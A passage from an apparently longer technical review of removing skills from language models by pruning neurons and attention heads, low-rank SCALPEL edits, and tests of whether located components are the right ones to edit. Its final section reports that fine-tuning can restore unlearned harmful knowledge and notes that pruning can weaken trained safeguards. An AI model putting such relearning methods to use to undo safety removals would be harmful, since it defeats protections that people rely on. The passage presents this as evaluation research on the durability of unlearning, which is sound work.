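They applied the score to feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and whole heads. An attention neuron is one entry of the vector $r$ that a head computes before applying its output matrix, so a head that computes 64 numbers has 64 attention neurons. To score a whole head, they took the mean or median importance of its neurons.

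### Neurons against whole heads

Pruning feed-forward neurons from OPT-6.7B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token by about 80% on code and about 20% on general text. When pruning stopped earlier, at a 5% drop on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled. The removal is clearly selective, but a model whose perplexity has doubled has lost much of its general ability. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

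To compare units of different sizes, Pochinkov and Schoots took the largest gap, at any point in the pruning, between the percentage drop on code and the percentage drop on general text. In the test that included whole heads, they counted a prediction as right if the correct token was among the model's top ten, and ignored the 50 most common tokens:

| Model | Gap from pruning whole heads | Gap from pruning attention neurons | Gap from pruning feed-forward neurons |
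|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15.1 | 37.6 | 65.6 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 15.1 | 35.0 | 65.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 18.9 | 37.4 | 38.7 |

The figures for OPT and Galactica, a Meta model for scientific text, are identical in two columns, which may be a copying error. On a simpler accuracy measure, feed-forward neurons scored higher than attention neurons in OPT (59.6 to 28.4) and Galactica (52.4 to 41.7), but the two scored about the same in Pythia (46.2 and 46.6). Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout explains this. OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout in their feed-forward layers, which may push neurons to specialise, and Pythia was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test this by training models that differ only in dropout.

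Removing whole heads came last in all three models, by a wide margin. This is stronger evidence against choosing heads by their activity than against removing heads. Averaging over a head's neurons can hide a few that respond mainly to code, and a head that is active on every kind of text may still be essential to only one skill. When Bair and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from switching them off, removing five heads stopped Qwen 2.5 14B from writing working programs and lowered its scores on general benchmarks by about two points. The tests also differed, since Pochinkov and Schoots measured how well a model predicts the tokens of existing files, which include comments in English, while Bair's team asked for new programs.

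Pruning attention neurons worked better for removing toxic language. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 6.5% of them from GPT-2 Large, and the share of its comments that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight changes, cut the share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. In Llama 2 7B, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. Toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, and the MMLU score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. The intact model produced only about 15 toxic comments in a thousand, all from a single prompt, so the test leaves little room to compare methods.

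After a second step of the same size, Llama 2's MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots saw no such collapse when they pruned only attention neurons, and suspect that a few very active feed-forward neurons matter for layer normalization. Pruning feed-forward neurons can therefore be more selective but also riskier.

Pochinkov and Schoots see another advantage in pruning, which is that it only isolates a skill, while a fine-tuning method that removes a skill can usually be reversed to strengthen it. This isn't strictly true, since Nguyen and colleagues found gains from removing heads, though most were small.

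### Low-rank changes spread over many layers

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that a head is too coarse a unit for two reasons. One head may serve several skills, so deleting it harms all of them. One skill may also depend on many heads and feed-forward networks, so deleting a few of them leaves the rest working. Instead of deleting anything, they add a small trained correction to the weight matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers:

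$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The original weights $W_0$ stay frozen. $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, so the correction depends on at most $r$ directions in the input. With $r = 2$, as in the main experiments, correcting a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix takes 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix. This is LoRA, a common technique for fine-tuning with few trainable parameters.

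The simplest case shows why such a correction can be finer than removing a head. Take a direction $a$ of length 1 and subtract the matrix's response to it:

$$(W_0 - W_0\, a a^\top)\,x = W_0\,\big(x - (a \cdot x)\,a\big)$$

The matrix no longer responds to the input's component along $a$ and acts on the rest of the input as before. If a head reads numbers along one direction and names along another, this change can remove the numbers and leave the names, whereas zeroing the head removes both.

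Fu and colleagues train the corrections on questions with one right and one wrong answer, such as "chat" and "chien" for the French word for "cat". The main part of the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x) + \lambda \left\lVert \tfrac{\alpha}{r} B A\, h(x') \right\rVert^2$$

where $y^+$ is the right answer, $y^-$ the wrong one and $h(x')$ the vector that enters the matrix on a piece of general text $x'$. The first two terms push the answers' probabilities together, and the last keeps the correction quiet on ordinary text. Two more penalties keep the corrections small and sparse.

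SCALPEL was compared with eight other ways of locating important components. Each of these was tested by adding noise to the ten components it ranked highest. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B and shows, for each skill, the rival method that lowered the target score most. The general score is the average over 24 kinds of task. The intact model has a perplexity of 11.1 and a general score of 50%.

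| Skill removed | Drop in target score (SCALPEL / rival) | Perplexity afterwards (SCALPEL / rival) | General score afterwards (SCALPEL / rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 / 18 points | 11.2 / 12.3 | 49% / 45% |
| Common sense | 21 / 18 points | 11.2 / 27.1 | 47% / 18% |
| Indirect objects | 43 / 38 points | 11.2 / 104 | 49% / 4% |
| Moral reasoning | 28 / 25 points | 11.1 / 16.6 | 50% / 38% |
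| Analogies | 20 / 11 points | 11.1 / 15.3 | 48% / 38% |

SCALPEL's advantage is that it causes much less collateral damage, as the last two columns show. This is especially true for indirect objects, where the strongest competing method broke the model. On the first four skills, SCALPEL's lead in the target score is only one or two questions, since each test set has roughly 40 questions at most.

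However, the methods compared with SCALPEL here add noise to ten components rather than ablating heads. Adding that noise is harsh and does nothing to protect general ability, while SCALPEL trains directly against harm to general text. The comparison shows that a trained edit beats untrained noise. Switching off a few well-chosen heads might do much better than noise, but Fu and colleagues did not test that.

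A larger set of results, covering 24 skills in the instruction-following version of the same model, is weaker. The average target score fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, and average perplexity rose from 11.1 to 13.9. The spatial reasoning score rose by 2.5 points when that skill was the one targeted for removal. Removing language generation raised perplexity to 50.6, and removing common sense lowered the general score by 12 points. Fu and colleagues expect broad skills such as dialogue to be hard to isolate because they share many of the same components with other skills.

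### What a score of zero means

The target score counts how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that could no longer distinguish them would score about 50%. The score fell from 100% to 0% on mathematics and from 82.5% to 0% on dialogue, so unless most of the answers were tied, the edited model nearly always gave the wrong answer the higher probability, which means it could still distinguish the two.

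As written, the training objective allows this, because nothing in its first two terms stops it from falling further once the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. Fu and colleagues note that the preference flipped on some of the indirect-object prompts. On one, the gap between the two probabilities went from 0.312 to −0.224.

A probability gap of zero is also ambiguous. When asked for the German word for "sun", the intact model gave "Sonne" a probability 0.923 higher than "Mond" (moon), while the edited model showed no gap. The two words may have become equally likely, or both may have become improbable because the model now gives a different answer. Only a different kind of test, such as translating a whole sentence, would show whether the model can still translate the word.

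Fu and colleagues also tried corrections of rank 1, 4 and 8. On common sense, rank 2 lowered the target score by 21 points, while the other ranks lowered it by only 3. They take the weaker results at higher ranks as evidence that a skill occupies very few dimensions. But a rank-8 correction can represent anything a rank-2 correction can, so if it removes less, the training must be the cause. The experiments support the weaker claim that small corrections are enough to lower a score.

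The argument about coarseness still has some force. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, ablating Bair's five mathematics heads barely changed the score on plain sums, while SCALPEL reduced the score on simple mathematics questions to zero in a model of the same size. The two tests differ, and the zero is suspect for the reason above. Still, a correction that covers every layer can at least affect skills that no five heads control. In larger models, the two number-fetching heads may also handle dates and clock times, in which case deleting them would cause the collateral harm that Fu and colleagues describe.

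### Whether finding a skill shows where to edit it

Head pruning and many forms of model editing rely on the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is where researchers have located it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption for facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

In one study, researchers first located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of the prompt and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. A fact seems to be stored in the layers that best restore the right answer. The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a false answer instead. They repeated the edit at different layers and checked whether it worked better at the layers that tracing had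 picked out.

Tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, where this edit is usually made, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing had found nothing.

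Hase and colleagues also tested erasing facts, which is closer to removing a skill than replacing facts is, along with other variants and three more editing methods. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so editing one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

The study covers short factual prompts, feed-forward layers and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn against applying it to other kinds of knowledge. The result matters less for head ablation, because a search that ranks heads by the damage from switching them off uses the same operation to locate a skill and to remove it. The heads it finds are, almost by construction, the ones whose removal damages the skill. Assuming that the located heads are the right ones to change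 becomes risky when a researcher locates them with one method, such as a classifier or an attention pattern, and changes them with another, such as fine-tuning.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that situation for heads and a behaviour. They used Alpaca-7B, a chat model built on Llama, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. They trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 of 1,024 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect across 16 random draws, which initially suggested that the chosen heads were special.

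Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with a trained one, so that each set of heads received the best edit they could find for it. Random heads now often did as well as the located ones, and both came close to the result of training the output matrices of every layer. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five each matched the full training, and none of the five had a particularly accurate classifier.

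This experiment adds a behaviour rather than removing one, so it doesn't show that deleting random heads would make a model less truthful. But it weakens any argument that uses a successful edit to infer where a behaviour is located. It also suggests that training can install a behaviour through heads that had little to do with it before, so a deleted skill might return if the model is trained further.

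### Whether the skill stays gone

A mask applied while the model runs gives no lasting protection, because anyone who controls the code can remove it and recover the original model. Changing the weights is harder to undo, but fine-tuning may still restore the skill.

How easily a zeroed head can regrow depends on which of its weights are zero. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$. The gradients for the output and value matrices are

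$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_O} = \sum_i g_i \Big(\sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, W_O^\top g_i\, x_j^\top$$

If only $W_O$ is zero, its gradient generally isn't, so ordinary fine-tuning starts to rebuild it, using the head's intact queries, keys and values. Similarly, fine-tuning can rebuild $W_V$ if only $W_V$ is zero. If both are zero, both gradients vanish and the head stays off. Pochinkov and Schoots zeroed the weights on both sides when they removed attention neurons, but only the value weights when they removed whole heads. Physically deleting a head also prevents it from regrowing. With any of these methods, other heads can still learn to do the removed head's work.

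Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured this kind of recovery for neurons. They took DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, and fine-tuned it for three passes over the data to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names, zeroed the top half, and then trained the model again on the same labelling task. The F1 score for all names went as follows, averaged over three runs:

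| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After 2 passes of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 8 passes of retraining | 0.928 |

The model lost nearly all of its performance, then regained 98% of its original score after two passes. Place names reappeared mostly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to similar words. Those neurons still represented their old concepts as well.

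The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so recovery in two is less striking than it looks. It could mean that much of the skill survived the pruning, or that DistilBERT learns this task quickly with or without those neurons. Pruning and then training a copy that had never learned the task would have distinguished these explanations. In the random control on DistilGPT2, zeroing a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, more than zeroing the place-name neurons did, so the selected neurons were not the ones this model needed most. The model also took longer to recover after random pruning, reaching 0.330 after two passes and 0.453 after eight.

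A literature search found no equivalent experiment for heads, in which researchers delete the heads behind a skill, retrain the model and measure how fast the skill returns. Older work on BERT may contain one. Pochinkov and Schoots call this test a useful next step for their own method, but did not run it because of the cost of retraining. They suspect that pruning is more likely than other methods to erase a behaviour instead of hiding it, but this is still a guess.

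The closest evidence about heads comes from models that continued training while they lost heads, such as Voita's translation model. Those experiments removed the least useful heads, so they show that the remaining heads can adapt, but not that they can replace the most important ones. Work on compression suggests that repair can also take little compute. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) restores models pruned for efficiency by adding back part of what selected heads lost, which worked slightly better than compensating the feed-forward layers.

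Methods that unlearn by adjusting weights have been tested this way for longer, and many did badly. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods lowered accuracy on the unwanted material to below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. One pass of fine-tuning on similar but different material raised it back above 45%, and five passes raised it to about 50%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the methods had masked the knowledge without erasing it. Newer methods resist recovery better, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still found that knowledge could be recovered after some of them.

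Researchers disagree about how much the fine-tuning data matter. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which a small dataset, or one only loosely related to the removed material, was enough to reverse unlearning. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on the forgotten examples made attacks strong, while indirect substitutes recovered far less. The training algorithm also mattered. One standard optimiser recovered nothing from any of the models, and another ruined their general ability, so neither was useful for comparing the robustness of the unlearning methods.

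A test of head pruning would therefore need several training settings and kinds of data. An experimenter could delete the five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tune one copy of the pruned model on a few worked sums and another on ordinary text, and record how many training steps each needs to recover its mathematics score. Giving the same training to a model that never had the skill would show how much of the recovery is new learning. Recovery would probably be quick if the deleted heads only fetch the numbers. Pruning can also weaken a model's trained safeguards, so the experiment should check those before and after pruning.
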